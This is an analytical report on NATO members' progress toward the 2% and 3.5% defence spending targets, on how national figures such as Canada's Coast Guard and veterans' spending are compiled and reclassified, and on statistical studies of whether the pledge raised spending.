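Poland was already spending nearly 2% of GDP on defence when it made the Wales pledge, and it has a national commitment to spend at least that much. Its spending stayed close to 2% until 2022, then rose by 48% after inflation in 2023 alone. Half of its defence budget now goes on equipment, up from 19% in 2014. Almost all of Poland's increase came after it had reached 2%, when it no longer risked criticism for falling short, so fear of Russia explains the increase more plausibly than the pledge does. Even Poland spent less than it had planned in 2025, for which NATO's tables published that year gave a figure of 4.48%.

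Germany's defence spending rose by 0.3 percentage points of GDP in the eight years to 2022 and by 0.93 in the next three. It narrowly reached 2% in 2024, the last year of the period set at Wales. NATO's 2025 tables put Germany's 2024 spending about $170 million above 2% of GDP. The March 2026 report gives the same spending figure, $94 billion, but its estimate of German GDP is 0.2% higher, which reduces the margin to about $10 million. A revision that small hardly matters for 2025 or 2026, since NATO's July estimate puts Germany at 2.69% this year. Rutte expects it to reach 3.5% in 2029.

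Canada's share rose to 1.44% in 2017 but fell to 1.18% by 2022, moving away from the guideline for several years despite its promise to move towards it. In 2025, its reported spending rose from 43.9 billion to 63.5 billion Canadian dollars, though some of the increase may be existing spending that was not previously counted. Under the Wales wording, Canada was in breach for years and now counts as a success, but ten years of steady increases would have paid for far more equipment than one large, late increase.

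In 2014, only Luxembourg, Hungary and Lithuania spent a smaller share of GDP on defence than Spain. Spain raised its spending by 45% after inflation in 2025 to reach 2% of GDP, and the share spent on equipment rose from 31% to 44%. It is now the main dissenter from the 5% commitment and renewed its objection around the time of the Ankara summit in July 2026, according to ICDS.

The Spanish dispute is about how much Spain's forces will cost, as well as whether "Allies" in the Hague declaration means all of them. In June 2025 Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez agreed that Spain would provide the forces NATO had asked of it, but said that spending 2.1% of GDP would be enough. Rutte replied that Spain could decide how to provide them, but that NATO was convinced Spain would need to spend 3.5%. He said that regular reports and the 2029 review would show who was right.

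Sánchez was in effect offering to be judged on an output measure, the forces Spain provides, instead of an input measure, its spending. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't check such a promise, because NATO doesn't publish how far each member has met its force targets. Spain's spending share will be public in 2029, but the evidence that could prove Sánchez right may not be.

### Progress towards 3.5%

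The March 2026 report listed three members above 3.5% in 2025: Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. The July revision added Estonia. NATO estimates that five members will be above 3.5% in 2026. Lithuania and Estonia lead, at 5.33% and 5.11%. Poland, at 4.68%, is slightly behind Latvia's 4.92%, and Greece only just passes the mark with 3.65%. The United States, which pressed hardest for the new target, is at 3.17%.

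NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), published on 7 July as the Ankara summit opened, also predicted that 17 members would meet the 1.5% for wider defence-related spending in 2026. ICDS pointed out that NATO's official figures don't cover progress towards the 1.5%, so readers have no table to check the 17 against. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, told the summit that his country was spending 5.4% on core defence and 1.5% on the wider category. His core figure is 0.3 percentage points above NATO's estimate.

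For Europe and Canada combined, 3.5% looks achievable. Their share rose by about 0.22 percentage points between 2025 and 2026, and it needs to rise by only 0.11 a year until 2035. But the commitment applies to each member, and ICDS counted ten that will be only slightly above 2% in 2026. Those ten would need to add roughly 0.17 points every year for nine years, and several have just reached 2% through a single large increase.

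Spending growth is already slowing. Europe and Canada raised spending by nearly 20% in 2025, and the July estimates imply a rise of about 11% in 2026. Portugal added €1.6 billion in 2025, its largest increase in a decade, and plans to add about €600 million in 2026, according to *Portugal* (2026), from the Portuguese news agency Lusa. Janes, a defence intelligence company, makes its own estimates and expects the average for members other than the United States to be only 2.5% in 2030, which would leave most of the increase to the last five years. Its figures don't closely match NATO's (it puts Montenegro below 1%, while NATO's tables show about 2%), so its forecast is best used as a guide to the pace of the increase.

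In the weeks before the Ankara summit, other members warned Albania that it could lose its role as host of the next summit if it didn't spend more, according to Metro's *NAVO* (2026), a Dutch news report. Albania and Czechia both raised their budgets, and NATO now expects them to pass 2% narrowly in 2026. Slovenia, at 1.61%, is the only member that NATO expects to fall short, and its new government has said that it will raise spending too. Threatening to take away a summit seems to have worked better than ten years of general criticism, but it is too early to be sure because NATO's estimate for Albania in 2025 was too high by about a third.

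The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made a broader threat in June 2026, when he said that his country's "annual NATO dues" would depend on other members meeting their targets. CSIS thought he might have meant the alliance's common funds. If so, the sum at stake is modest. The United States pays about 15% of the €4.6 billion total, or roughly €700 million a year, while Spain alone would have to spend about €25 billion more a year to go from 2% to 3.5% of GDP.

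### Cause, additional spending and military strength

The number of members spending at least 2% of GDP on defence barely changed in the eight years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, then rose from 7 to 28 in the three years after it. The invasion, the pledge or both could explain the rise. Sweden's record suggests that a threat can raise spending without a pledge. Sweden was outside NATO until 2024 and had not made the Wales pledge, yet it raised its defence spending by 64% after inflation between 2014 and 2022, about twice the increase for Europe and Canada. Separating the effect of the threat from that of the pledge requires statistical comparisons between countries with different exposure to each.

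Compliance is also a poor guide to which governments increased their spending most. Britain was above 2% in every year from 2014 to 2024, and its real spending rose by about 24% over that period. Spain was below 2% throughout, but its real spending rose by 92%. The figures don't show what either government would have spent without a pledge, though Spain's larger increase leaves more to explain.

It is even harder to tell from a percentage what the money bought. In 2014 Greece was one of three compliant members, but it spent 77% of its defence budget on personnel, including pensions, and 8% on equipment. CSIS found that members' average equipment share has since risen from 13% to nearly 32%, which suggests that the extra money has not all gone on salaries.

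The number of military personnel has changed much less than budgets have. Real spending by Europe and Canada roughly doubled between 2014 and 2025, while their armed forces grew from 1.89 million to 2.03 million. Poland alone added about 154,000. Without Poland and the four countries that joined after 2014, the total fell by about 4%. Britain met the 2% pledge throughout, but its forces shrank from 141,400 in 2015 to 126,100 in 2025. Better weapons may well make up for fewer soldiers, but the 2% figure doesn't measure whether they do.

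## How the figures are made and who checks them

In 2025 NATO published an estimate of 62,713 million Canadian dollars (C$) for Canada's defence spending that year, or 2.01% of GDP. Canada's defence ministry supplied the figure, as defence ministries do for every NATO member. Canada's figure is a useful example because its journalists and members of parliament have since scrutinised what it includes.

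### From a ministry to the published table

A defence ministry can't just copy its budget into its return to NATO, because NATO's definition of defence spending also covers spending by other departments. HillNotes' *Making Sense of Canada’s Defence Spending* (2025), from the research service of Canada's parliament, lists what Canada adds. The additions include defence-related spending by the Coast Guard, the foreign ministry, the government's IT agency and the Treasury Board, and direct payments to retired members of the forces. Canada also adds spending by several departments and agencies that it doesn't name, for national security reasons. The ministry reports what Canada has spent and what it expects to spend.

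NATO provides the GDP figures used to calculate each country's spending share, drawing on data from the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. This prevents a government from raising its share by using its own low GDP forecast. Canada's defence ministry uses NATO's GDP figures, according to the Government of Canada's *Defence Policy*, while the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who examines public finances for parliament, calculates GDP separately. Two official Canadian sources can therefore publish different percentages for the same budget.

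A payment counts in the year the government makes it. The Parliamentary Budget Officer contrasts this cash basis with the accrual basis of Canada's own budget, which spreads the cost of a ship or an aircraft over the years it is used. The difference can be large for a small country. Bulgaria's share rose from 1.45% in 2018 to 3.14% in 2019 and fell back to 1.59% in 2020, because it paid for new American fighter aircraft in advance.

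NATO sometimes has to supply a missing number itself. Its 2025 tables leave Germany's spending for that year blank, but the total for Europe and Canada includes an amount for Germany. Subtracting every other member's spending from that total leaves $95,664 million, which is 2.00% of the German GDP in the same tables. NATO evidently assumed that Germany would meet the 2% guideline exactly. The notes under the table don't mention this assumption, which was reasonable but produced a figure that turned out to be too low.

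NATO publishes very little about what its staff question or correct. It says that it collects the data from members and publishes it, and mentions no audit. NATO's board of auditors examines NATO's own bodies and common funds, not national defence budgets. About three weeks before NATO published its revised tables, Mark Rutte and the unnamed NATO sources cited in Nieuws.nl's *Minstens drie NAVO-landen staken toch te weinig in defensie* (2026) said that three members had missed the 2% target in 2025.

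The tables give each member's total, its share of GDP and its annual growth, and they split spending into equipment, personnel, infrastructure and everything else. They don't list agencies or programmes, so a reader can't find the Coast Guard in Canada's total. The Insider's *Европа стремительно наращивает оборонные бюджеты* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the July 2026 edition, criticised NATO for not explaining how individual countries reached their levels.

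### What counts as defence spending

NATO defines core defence spending as payments made by a national government specifically to meet the needs of its own armed forces, those of other members, or the alliance as a whole. Spending by regional and local governments doesn't count. Most disputes concern borderline items.

| Item | NATO's published rule |
|---|---|
| Pensions | Count, for retired military staff and retired civilian staff of military departments |
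| Coast guards, police, interior ministry troops | Count in proportion to the forces that have military training and equipment, can serve under direct military authority, and could realistically deploy abroad |
| Airfields, weather services and other mixed civil-military activities | Only the military part counts, and only if a government can separate or estimate it |
| Research and development | Counts, even if it produces no equipment |
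| Peacekeeping and humanitarian operations | Count, including when another ministry pays |
| Military aid to another member | Counts for the giver, not the recipient |
| Military aid to partner countries | Only contributions to approved trust funds managed by NATO count |
| Civil defence | Does not count |
| War damage payments | Do not count |

The rule on aid to partners seems to conflict with the Hague declaration of 2025. NATO's page, updated in June 2026, excludes direct military aid, but in the declaration, leaders said they would count direct contributions to Ukraine's defence and its arms industry as defence spending. Both could be true if the aid counts towards the wider 1.5% category and not towards the 3.5% core, but neither text makes this clear. For a government that sends Ukraine a lot of weapons, which category the aid falls under could determine whether it meets the core floor.

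NATO tightened its definition of defence spending in 2004, when members agreed to stop counting paramilitary forces unless they were trained and equipped to support the military and could realistically be deployed to do so. NATO recalculated spending back to 2002 under the new definition, which significantly lowered the reported figures for France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Turkey. France and Italy have large police forces with military status, which they could count under the old definition.

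The 2004 revision is a good model for changing a definition, because NATO announced the change, named the countries it affected and restated the figures for earlier years. This was probably easier because the 2% guideline did not become public until 2006, so a government had little to lose when its percentage fell. The same revision today could push several members below a minimum their leaders have promised to meet.

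### Canada's Coast Guard and veterans

Canada used to count only a small part of its Coast Guard budget as defence spending. Before the Coast Guard changed ministries, the Western Standard, a Canadian news site, reported figures given to parliament that put the amount at C$337.1 million. On 2 September 2025 the government moved the Coast Guard from the fisheries ministry to National Defence, which allowed Canada to count its whole annual budget of C$2.4 billion, according to the Western Standard.

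Scott Anderson, a Conservative member of parliament, asked officials whether the Coast Guard's budget would now count towards the 2%. Ty Curran, from the defence ministry, replied that the ministry's budget "counts towards NATO spending", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. His answer was about which ministry pays, but NATO's published rule is based on what a force can do and also covers forces paid for by other ministries. Moving an unchanged Coast Guard from one ministry to another should therefore not change how much of its budget qualifies.

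The Conservative defence critic, James Bezan, called the move "creative accounting" and told a parliamentary committee that it added no real military capability. He also claimed that the Coast Guard had never counted before, which was wrong. But he argued in The Hill Times' *Enlisting Coast Guard to buoy defence spending expected to hit choppy waters* that the ships might need arms and military personnel on board to count in full, which is close to what NATO's rule requires. The government could strengthen its case by giving the Coast Guard military training and tasks, but it would have to do this for most of the organisation to justify counting most of the budget.

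Payments to veterans involve more money and have attracted less attention. The figures given to parliament before the transfer included C$3.7 billion for veterans' pensions and benefits. For 2025–26, Veterans Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* lists more than C$7.8 billion and states that all of the department's spending contributes to the NATO target. It describes disability benefits as eligible under NATO's accounting method, but NATO's public definition mentions only retirement pensions. NATO may well have a more detailed rule that allows them, but outsiders can't confirm this.

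Together the Coast Guard and the veterans' department could account for about C$6.2 billion of Canada's reported increase in 2025, as follows:

- Coast Guard: 2.4 − 0.3 = C$2.1 billion
- Veterans: 7.8 − 3.7 = C$4.1 billion

Canada's reported total rose by C$19.6 billion, and the two items make up nearly a third of that increase. Without them, Canada would have spent about 1.8% of GDP instead of 2.00%. This is an upper estimate of their effect, because veterans' benefits may also have become more expensive. The items don't explain the remaining increase of more than C$13 billion, and Canada did buy things with that money. Unpublished's *Canada meets NATO defence target, but opposition says it's 'creative accounting'* (2026) lists a pay rise for the forces, new radar, satellites and a C$307 million rifle contract, as well as the transfer of aircraft from the transport ministry.

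Some smaller items are also doubtful. Canada counted pensions for former civilian employees of the foreign ministry and the government's IT agency, according to the Western Standard, although NATO's published rule covers civilian pensioners of military departments. The same article mentions C$200,000 for planting about 14,450 trees at military housing sites. The trees are less of a problem than the pensions, because housing for the forces plausibly meets a military need.

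The unnamed bodies' spending is harder to judge. It came to C$1.2 billion before the transfer, about as much as Canada then counted for the Coast Guard, the foreign ministry's peacekeeping work and the IT agency combined. Intelligence agencies' budgets are normally secret, but this means nobody outside government can check whether the money belongs in the total.

NATO appears to have accepted the spending figures Canada reported. Its March 2026 estimate put Canada at 2.00%, and Canada was not among the members it revised to below 2% in July. But NATO has not published a decision on any individual item. The Government of Canada's *Canada achieves the 2% of gross domestic product defence spending benchmark* (2026), released shortly before the financial year ended on 31 March, says that the total of over C$63 billion includes eligible spending across government.

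Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer comes closer to an independent check, though its remit is different. The office's review of the ministry's investment plans left out the Coast Guard and did not assess the plans against NATO's targets. Its earlier work on forecasts was more useful. When the ministry predicted in 2024 that spending would reach 1.76% of GDP, the office assumed that equipment spending would be 25% below plan because of likely delays, and concluded that total spending would fall short of the prediction. A similar discount might have shown NATO's readers in March 2026 that the plans of Albania, Czechia and Slovenia were too optimistic.

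### Italy, Spain and Britain

In NATO's 2025 tables, Italy's reported spending rose from €32.7 billion in 2024 to €45.3 billion in 2025. That was an increase of 35% after inflation, and it took spending from 1.50% to 2.01% of GDP. According to press reports that spring, the government planned to reach 2% largely by counting existing spending, including on its coast guard and its militarised financial police. If so, Italy was again counting the kind of force that the 2004 revision had excluded, though parts of those forces may well meet NATO's conditions. Italy was still above 2% after the July 2026 revision, so NATO seems to have accepted its total too, but the tables don't separate reclassified money from new money.

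In Spain the argument was over spending with both military and civilian uses. About a sixth of the €10.5 billion that the government added in April 2025 to reach 2% of GDP was for equipment that is also used in emergencies and natural disasters. That is roughly 0.1% of GDP, so Spain would have reported about 1.9% without it. NATO's rule excludes civil defence but includes spending on the armed forces, and Spain has a military unit for fires and floods. Whether a helicopter counts, for example, therefore depends on who uses it as well as what it is for. As with Canada, NATO accepted the total and published nothing about the disputed spending.

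Britain had a similar argument over pensions ten years earlier. Its return for 2015 included roughly £800 million of war pensions and £400 million of contributions to United Nations peacekeeping, neither of which it had counted before. The House of Commons defence committee accepted in 2016 that the return followed NATO's criteria, though its members disliked the change. In NATO's tables, British spending was 2.03% of GDP in 2015, and it would have been just below 2% without the war pensions.

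### Reclassification and misreporting

Most of these cases probably broke no rule. A government makes a permitted reclassification when it starts to count something the definition already allowed, and it misreports when it counts something the definition excludes or money it did not spend. By the committee's reading, Britain's counting of war pensions was a permitted reclassification. Counting the whole Canadian Coast Guard looks harder to justify under the published rule, but calling it misreporting would require knowing what Canada told NATO about the Coast Guard's military role.

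The shortfalls in Albania, Czechia and Slovenia were different, because they came from spending plans that proved too high. One missed forecast can be an honest mistake, but repeated forecasts of exactly 2% that were later revised down would be more suspicious.

Reclassifying existing spending adds no security, even when the rules permit it. It also makes a pledge look more effective than it is, because the reported increase exceeds the real one. Restating earlier years would solve most of this problem. If Canada had also counted the full Coast Guard and all veterans' spending in its 2024 figure, the rise from 2024 to 2025 would fairly measure new money. But NATO's 2024 figure for Canada fell slightly between the 2025 and 2026 tables, so it seems that nobody restated it.

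### The wider 1.5%

Core defence spending has a written definition, but the 1.5% category for wider defence-related spending has only a list of purposes, such as protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening the arms industry. The Atlantic Council's *NATO’s spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* pointed out that NATO leaders had not agreed on definitions, a list of eligible spending, oversight or reporting standards for this category.

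A year later this had apparently changed little, judging by papers from two foundations that disagree about much else, the conservative Heritage Foundation in America and the Heinrich Böll Foundation in Germany, which is linked to the Green party. Heritage's *How to Spend Money Wisely* still called the target "nebulous" in June 2026 and warned that members might count projects with no relevance to security. The Böll Foundation's *sustainability for resilience* described NATO's procedures for the 3.5% as mature but the definition of the 1.5% as opaque, and expected more clarity during 2026.

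Checking core spending means deciding whether a payment serves the armed forces. That can be difficult, as the Canadian case shows, but most tanks and soldiers' salaries clearly do. Checking the wider category means deciding whether a payment makes the country more resilient, and almost any port, railway or data network does so to some extent. In core spending, only the military share of a mixed project counts, but there is no published equivalent of this rule for the wider category. NATO's public explanation also leaves unclear whether spending by regional and local governments counts, although they often run emergency services and maintain roads.

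The wider category also has no historical series like NATO's for core spending, which goes back to 1949 and shows whether a member that reaches 2% used to spend less. Without one, readers can't tell whether a country that reports 1.5% has doubled its spending on resilience or added up programmes it already had.

Members have so far proposed both new projects and old ones with a new purpose. Italy has suggested port improvements in Genoa and La Spezia. Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands want to count the cost of restoring passenger trains on a line between Antwerp and the Ruhr. A railway that can carry tanks to eastern Europe is a reasonable military investment, but it is unclear whether this one has been designed to do so.

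The Italian government also tried and failed to count its €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily towards the spending target, which suggests that some limit exists even without a written definition. But the limit doesn't constrain Italy much. At 1.5% of GDP, Italy has to find about €34 billion of eligible spending every year, and the bridge would supply only about 4% of that if built over ten years. Ordinary spending on roads, networks and emergency services contributes far more to the total but attracts much less attention.

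NATO expects 17 members to meet the 1.5% pledge in 2026 and five to meet the 3.5% pledge. The more likely explanation for the gap is that much of the 1.5% was already being spent and governments have started to count it, though resilience may simply have been in better shape than the armed forces. NATO's official tables leave out the 1.5% category, as ICDS noted, so outsiders can't test either explanation.

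### Annual plans and the 2029 review

Members must now submit a plan every year for reaching 3.5%. As CSIS noted, this departs from the Wales pledge, under which members agreed to review their progress but not to submit annual plans. The plans let other members object several years before the deadline, whereas a report on past spending can reveal a failure only after it has happened.

NATO's public page on the commitment describes the plans but doesn't reproduce them or explain what makes a path credible. Some governments publish multi-year budgets, which give a partial view. When Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, complained in June 2026 that some members had failed to show a credible path, the public had no common set of documents to check his claim against.

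Even without the plans, a member's spending can be compared with a steady rise to the target. A member that spent 2% in 2025 and raised its share evenly would reach 2.6% in 2029 and 3.5% in 2035. A member still at 2.1% in 2029 would have to add 1.4 percentage points over the remaining six years, or about 0.23 a year. That is possible, since several members have added more in a single year, but a government that postpones most of the increase leaves it to later governments.

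In 2029 members will review the "trajectory and balance of spending" in light of the strategic environment and updated capability targets. Under this wording they could change the pace, or the split between the 3.5% and the 1.5%, as well as judge who is on course. A member that is behind by then will have a vote on whether the target still makes sense, and others may side with it if Russia seems less threatening. The Atlantic Council noted that the review is also the first progress check the leaders scheduled for the wider category, four years after they created it.

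### Estimates from outside NATO

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes its own estimates of military spending for most of the world, using open sources and a definition that partly overlaps with NATO's. For example, SIPRI includes military pensions but excludes veterans' benefits, so it would leave out some of the spending that Canada counts.

The two sets of figures can put a country on different sides of 2%. For Germany in 2024, SIPRI estimated $88.5 billion, or 1.9% of GDP, while NATO's 2025 tables gave $93.7 billion, or 2.00%. That gap of about 6% determined whether Germany had met the Wales guideline in the guideline's final year. For Poland, SIPRI's figure was higher, at $38.0 billion against NATO's $34.5 billion, so SIPRI's estimates aren't simply NATO's figures with the padding removed. A gap between the two is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't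 prove misreporting.

SIPRI counted 18 NATO members spending at least 2% of GDP in 2024, the same number as NATO's revised count. The match is partly a coincidence, since SIPRI's 18 did not include Germany. SIPRI's figures are also only partly independent, because its researchers rely on official publications, including NATO's. They can apply a different definition to the spending a government discloses, but they can't see secret budget lines.

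Since the early 1980s, the United Nations has asked governments to report their military spending on a standard form. Taking part is voluntary, and the UN doesn't verify the answers. Participation peaked at around 80 countries in the early 2000s but had fallen to around 40, or about a fifth of the UN's members, by the late 2010s. NATO has a figure for every member with armed forces, probably because members have agreed to a minimum spending level and notice when a country's figure is missing.

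### Checking forces as well as money

NATO also examines what members' forces can do. Its defence planning process runs in four-year cycles. The alliance works out what forces it needs and divides them among the members as capability targets. A member can argue about its own targets but can't veto them alone. Members then answer detailed questions about their forces, NATO staff assess the answers, and the other members discuss each assessment.

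These reviews are more demanding than any check NATO applies to the spending tables. An assessor can ask whether a brigade has enough ammunition, trained crews and transport to reach where it would fight. A brigade that lacks them may cost nearly as much as one that doesn't, so the percentage of GDP would barely differ. The reviews still depend heavily on information from the member itself, but the member has to answer questions from people who know what to ask and may have to fight alongside its troops.

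Outsiders can't see most of the results, for the reasons that Douglas Lute gave. The worry about helping an enemy is a good reason, because a list of which members lack air defence missiles would be very useful to Russia. NATO could still publish the percentage of targets that members have met as a group, though a single total would do little to settle an argument about one country. As long as individual results stay secret, a government has to explain a shortfall in forces only to its allies, in private, but must also explain a shortfall in spending to its newspapers and parliament, so it has more reason to fix the spending first.

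## Statistical studies of whether the NATO pledge raised spending

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and NATO's leaders made the 2% pledge that September. A rise in defence spending from 2015 could be due to the annexation, the pledge or both. Comparing members' budgets before and after 2014 can't separate their effects, because every member made the pledge and every government had seen the annexation.

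Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and President Trump's pressure on allies in both of his terms could also explain why spending rose. PBS's *All NATO members projected to hit old spending target* (2025) attributed the push for higher spending to both. Stars and Stripes (2026) quoted a research institute that credited American pressure with much of the recent increase in Europe, where spending grew by 12.6% in 2025. Bolouri, Lohse and Qari (2026), in *Can Europe Deliver NATO’s Five Percent?*, connect the 5% target with shifting American priorities. These judgements are sensible, but they are not statistical tests of what raised spending.

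Many European governments cut defence spending after the 2008 financial crisis, and they would probably have restored some of it as their finances recovered, even without the pledge.

To measure the pledge's effect, researchers have to estimate what members would have spent without it. They have tried to do this by comparing members with countries that never made the pledge, and by comparing members with one another.

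### The Nordic comparison

In *Pledge and Forget?*, Becker (2024) compared Denmark and Norway, which made the pledge, with Finland and Sweden, which were then outside NATO. He used difference-in-differences, which here means subtracting the non-members' change in spending from the members' change. In an invented example, the members raise their spending from 1.3% to 1.6% of GDP, while the non-members go from 1.3% to 1.4%. The increases are 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the pledge is 0.2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both pairs would have changed by the same amount without the pledge. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether spending in the two groups moved in parallel before the pledge.

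In *NATO Responsibility Sharing*, Becker says he thinks the Nordic countries pass this check because their budgets had followed roughly similar tracks, which he attributes to their governments' similar views of Russia. Between 2014 and 2020, Norway and Denmark then diverged substantially from Sweden and Finland. He concludes that the pledge raised spending, particularly on equipment, though the abstract of the 2024 article doesn't give the size of either effect. He attributes the increases to the influence NATO lets allies have on one another's defence planning, in public and in private. He also thinks low spenders mostly wanted to be good allies, and that their views of Russia had not converged much.

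The comparison countries faced a similar threat. Norway and Finland border Russia, while Denmark and Sweden don't. If anything, Finland and Sweden had more reason to arm, since NATO had no duty to defend them. Stronger fear among the non-members would have made any effect of the pledge harder to see, which helps Becker's case.

But with only four countries, one large purchase can distort the result, as when Bulgaria's payment for fighter aircraft doubled its spending share for a single year. Norway is also a problem if the comparison uses shares of GDP, because low oil and gas prices in 2020 reduced the value of its output and so raised its defence share.

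The end date also matters. Sweden's spending had grown strongly by 2022, so the wide gap in 2020 may partly reflect Sweden starting its increases later. If so, the pledge brought increases forward by a few years but had less effect on the eventual level of spending. Earlier increases would still be useful to an alliance worried about Russia.

Becker also compared NATO and EU members more broadly, category by category. This comparison includes more countries, but they are less well matched. The EU members outside NATO at the time included Ireland, Malta and Austria, which had much less to fear from Russia than Poland did. As a result, NATO members' response to Russia's annexation of Crimea can be mistaken for a response to the pledge.

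Both comparisons measure the combined effect of everything NATO membership brought after 2014, including the pledge, American complaints and joint planning. Becker would count the planning as part of how the pledge works, which is fair, but a group that copied the 2% figure without NATO's staff and meetings couldn't expect the same result.

Becker also has a stake in the answer. Douglas Lute, his former ambassador at NATO, told the Foreign Policy Research Institute that the two of them were "present at the creation" of the pledge. An independent replication would be valuable, particularly as Becker co-wrote much of the other research on the subject, though his involvement is no reason to dismiss the finding.

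### Members below 2% and changes of government

Blum and Potrafke (2019), in *Does a Change of Government Influence Compliance with International Agreements?*, used differences among NATO members to study whether a new government keeps a promise that its predecessor signed. It might not, because it has its own election promises to pay for and wouldn't be breaking its own word by missing the target.

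The data cover 27 members from 2010 to 2018, and the outcome is the yearly growth rate of the share of GDP each member spends on defence. After Wales, this growth rate was 9.8 percentage points higher in countries that had been below 2% the year before and had not changed government. The difference is in the share's growth rate, not in the share itself. For a country spending 1.20% of GDP, it is the difference between falling to about 1.15% the next year and rising to about 1.27%.

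That is a large effect, but it is close to what a simple before-and-after comparison gives. The average member's share had been shrinking by 3.8% a year before the summit. Afterwards, the share grew by 6.1% a year in countries that were below 2% and had no change of government, a difference of 9.9 percentage points. The estimate therefore comes close to assuming that members would have kept cutting at the old rate even after Russia annexed Crimea.

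Members already above 2% provide another baseline. Their shares fell by an average of 0.8% a year after the summit, so using them as the baseline would reduce the difference to 6.9 points. But only a few countries were ever in this group, and they were an odd mix. The United States was cutting its budget from a very high level. Poland joined the group when it reached 2% in 2015 and then let its share fall, which made the members below 2% look better by comparison.

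Some versions of the model account for Russia's annexation of Crimea by treating members that border Russia separately from 2014 onwards. Blum and Potrafke say that this, together with adjustments for each year, separates the effect of the Russian threat from that of the target. That is true only if fear of Russia affected all other members equally or not at all. Romania does not border Russia, but it faces Crimea across the Black Sea, and by 2018 it was spending almost 2% of GDP on defence.

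To study changes of government, they scored each government from 1 (right-wing) to 5 (left-wing) and counted a shift of at least two points as a large change.

| Members below 2% after the summit | Average yearly growth in share of GDP | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No change of government | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| Small change | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Large change | 0.9% | 0% |

After controlling for other factors, a large left-right change of government reduced growth in defence spending by up to 4.8 points. The direction of the change didn't seem to matter. Portugal moved left and Croatia moved right, and both then reduced their shares. However, *NATO Burden Sharing after the Wales Summit* (2022), which compares combinations of conditions across members, includes left-wing government and tight budgets among the relevant conditions. Blum and Potrafke reached the same conclusion about changes of government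 when they used SIPRI's spending figures, even though SIPRI put Britain below 2% in every year and France above it.

This comparison may not isolate the effect of the promise, even though all of these countries had signed it and had seen Russia annex Crimea. Only six members spending below 2% of GDP had a large change of government: Canada, Croatia, Denmark, Italy, Portugal and Spain. None of them borders Russia, while Latvia and Norway, Blum and Potrafke's examples of stable governments that raised spending, both do. Controlling separately for border states removes some of this overlap, but with six countries, two of which changed government only in 2018, it is hard to be confident that politics rather than geography explains the gap.

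If the result is right, long deadlines probably weaken a pledge. Most democracies will change government at least once in ten years, and Blum and Potrafke estimate that a large change cancels about half of the extra growth.

### Interests and compliance

Countries that join environmental agreements promise costly pollution cuts that often nobody can force them to make, much as NATO members promised to spend on defence. The "interest-based" framework tries to explain which countries sign and comply by looking at their vulnerability, meaning how much they suffer from the pollution, and their abatement cost, meaning what they would pay to reduce their own. *Setting targets* (Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck, 2025) applied this framework to the Wales pledge, treating vulnerability as exposure to security threats and abatement cost as the cost of reaching 2% of GDP and 20% on equipment.

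The framework predicts that an exposed country already spending close to 2% of GDP will support the pledge early and keep it, while a distant country spending 1% will agree late, ask for softer wording and be slow to comply. Becker and colleagues found that exposure and existing spending both affected the order in which members agreed and how far they later complied.

Researchers built a dataset of NATO members' total spending and equipment shares, and interviewed people who had taken part in the negotiations. According to the University of Bergen's *CNA applied in Peace Research*, they used the interviews to reconstruct the sequence of agreement, and combined regression with coincidence analysis. Regression estimates how much each factor contributes on average. Coincidence analysis looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome, so it can show, for instance, that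 exposure is enough only if compliance is also cheap.

Members' starting points in 2014 show how the framework applies. Poland needed another 0.14% of GDP to reach 2% and felt threatened by Russia, while Spain needed another 1.08% and did not feel threatened. Germany needed another 0.84%, which was a large sum because it had Europe's largest economy. This fits the German ambassador's insistence on softer wording. Latvia and Lithuania are more informative because they were highly exposed but had typically spent less than 1%. By 2018 Latvia had reached 2% and Lithuania was just short of it, so exposure outweighed cost in at least these two countries.

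The framework explains compliance well enough to raise doubt about whether the pledge increased spending. If the members that complied were those facing the greatest threat and the lowest cost, many of them might have spent the money anyway. The pledge would then mostly reflect what governments already wanted. The 2025 finding is also hard to reconcile with Becker's view that solidarity was the main motive, since a country that raises its budget to be a good ally should do so whether or not it is close to Russia.

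The two can be reconciled if the pledge mainly changes the behaviour of governments that were already half persuaded to spend more. Governments that see no threat would ignore it, and those that see a serious one would raise spending anyway. The record up to 2023 seems consistent with this. Marsh, Martins and Mawdsley (2024) reported that military spending in the EU countries that belonged to NATO had risen by almost 50% since 2014, from €145 billion to a forecast €215 billion at constant prices. Although all these countries had made the same pledge, the paper found that a handful had been galvanised and that there was no common response.

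### American pressure

American presidents complained about allied spending long before 2014, which gives researchers more variation to study than the pledge, which happened only once. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) collected presidents' statements about allies and compared them with spending in the four categories that NATO tracks, while also considering other predictors, including economic growth and unemployment. They concluded that negative language was at best ineffective and might reduce allies' contributions in the long run.

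The study's result is hard to interpret because presidents choose whom to criticise. They are most likely to shame a government that spends little and has no plans to spend more, so criticism and low spending would go together even if the criticism did some good. The study also came out before 2025, when Trump demanded 5% and doubts about American protection had grown. A complaint does an ally very little harm compared with losing American protection or the right to host a summit. The institute that credited American pressure with the recent increases may therefore be right about 2025 even if shaming achieved nothing earlier.

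The finding on shaming gives the Nordic comparison some support. Presidents complained about Norway and Denmark as NATO members, but could not accuse Finland and Sweden of missing a pledge they had never made. If the complaints made little difference, the pledge and NATO's planning are more likely to explain the gap.

### Ships and maintenance

*Gunboats and butter* (2024) examines what members stopped buying rather than how much they spent. The United States protects the main sea routes to Europe partly for its own trade, so it can't credibly threaten to abandon them. The study argues that allies under pressure to spend more on defence will put the money into things the Americans might not provide, or things that bring benefits at home, and will let their navies shrink.

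The data cover the total tonnage of naval and armed coast guard vessels in 22 coastal NATO members, excluding the United States, from 2009 to 2019. They come from the yearbook *Jane's Fighting Ships*. Average tonnage was 18% lower in the years after the pledge. Tonnage relative to GDP fell by between 13% and 17% of its average for the whole period.

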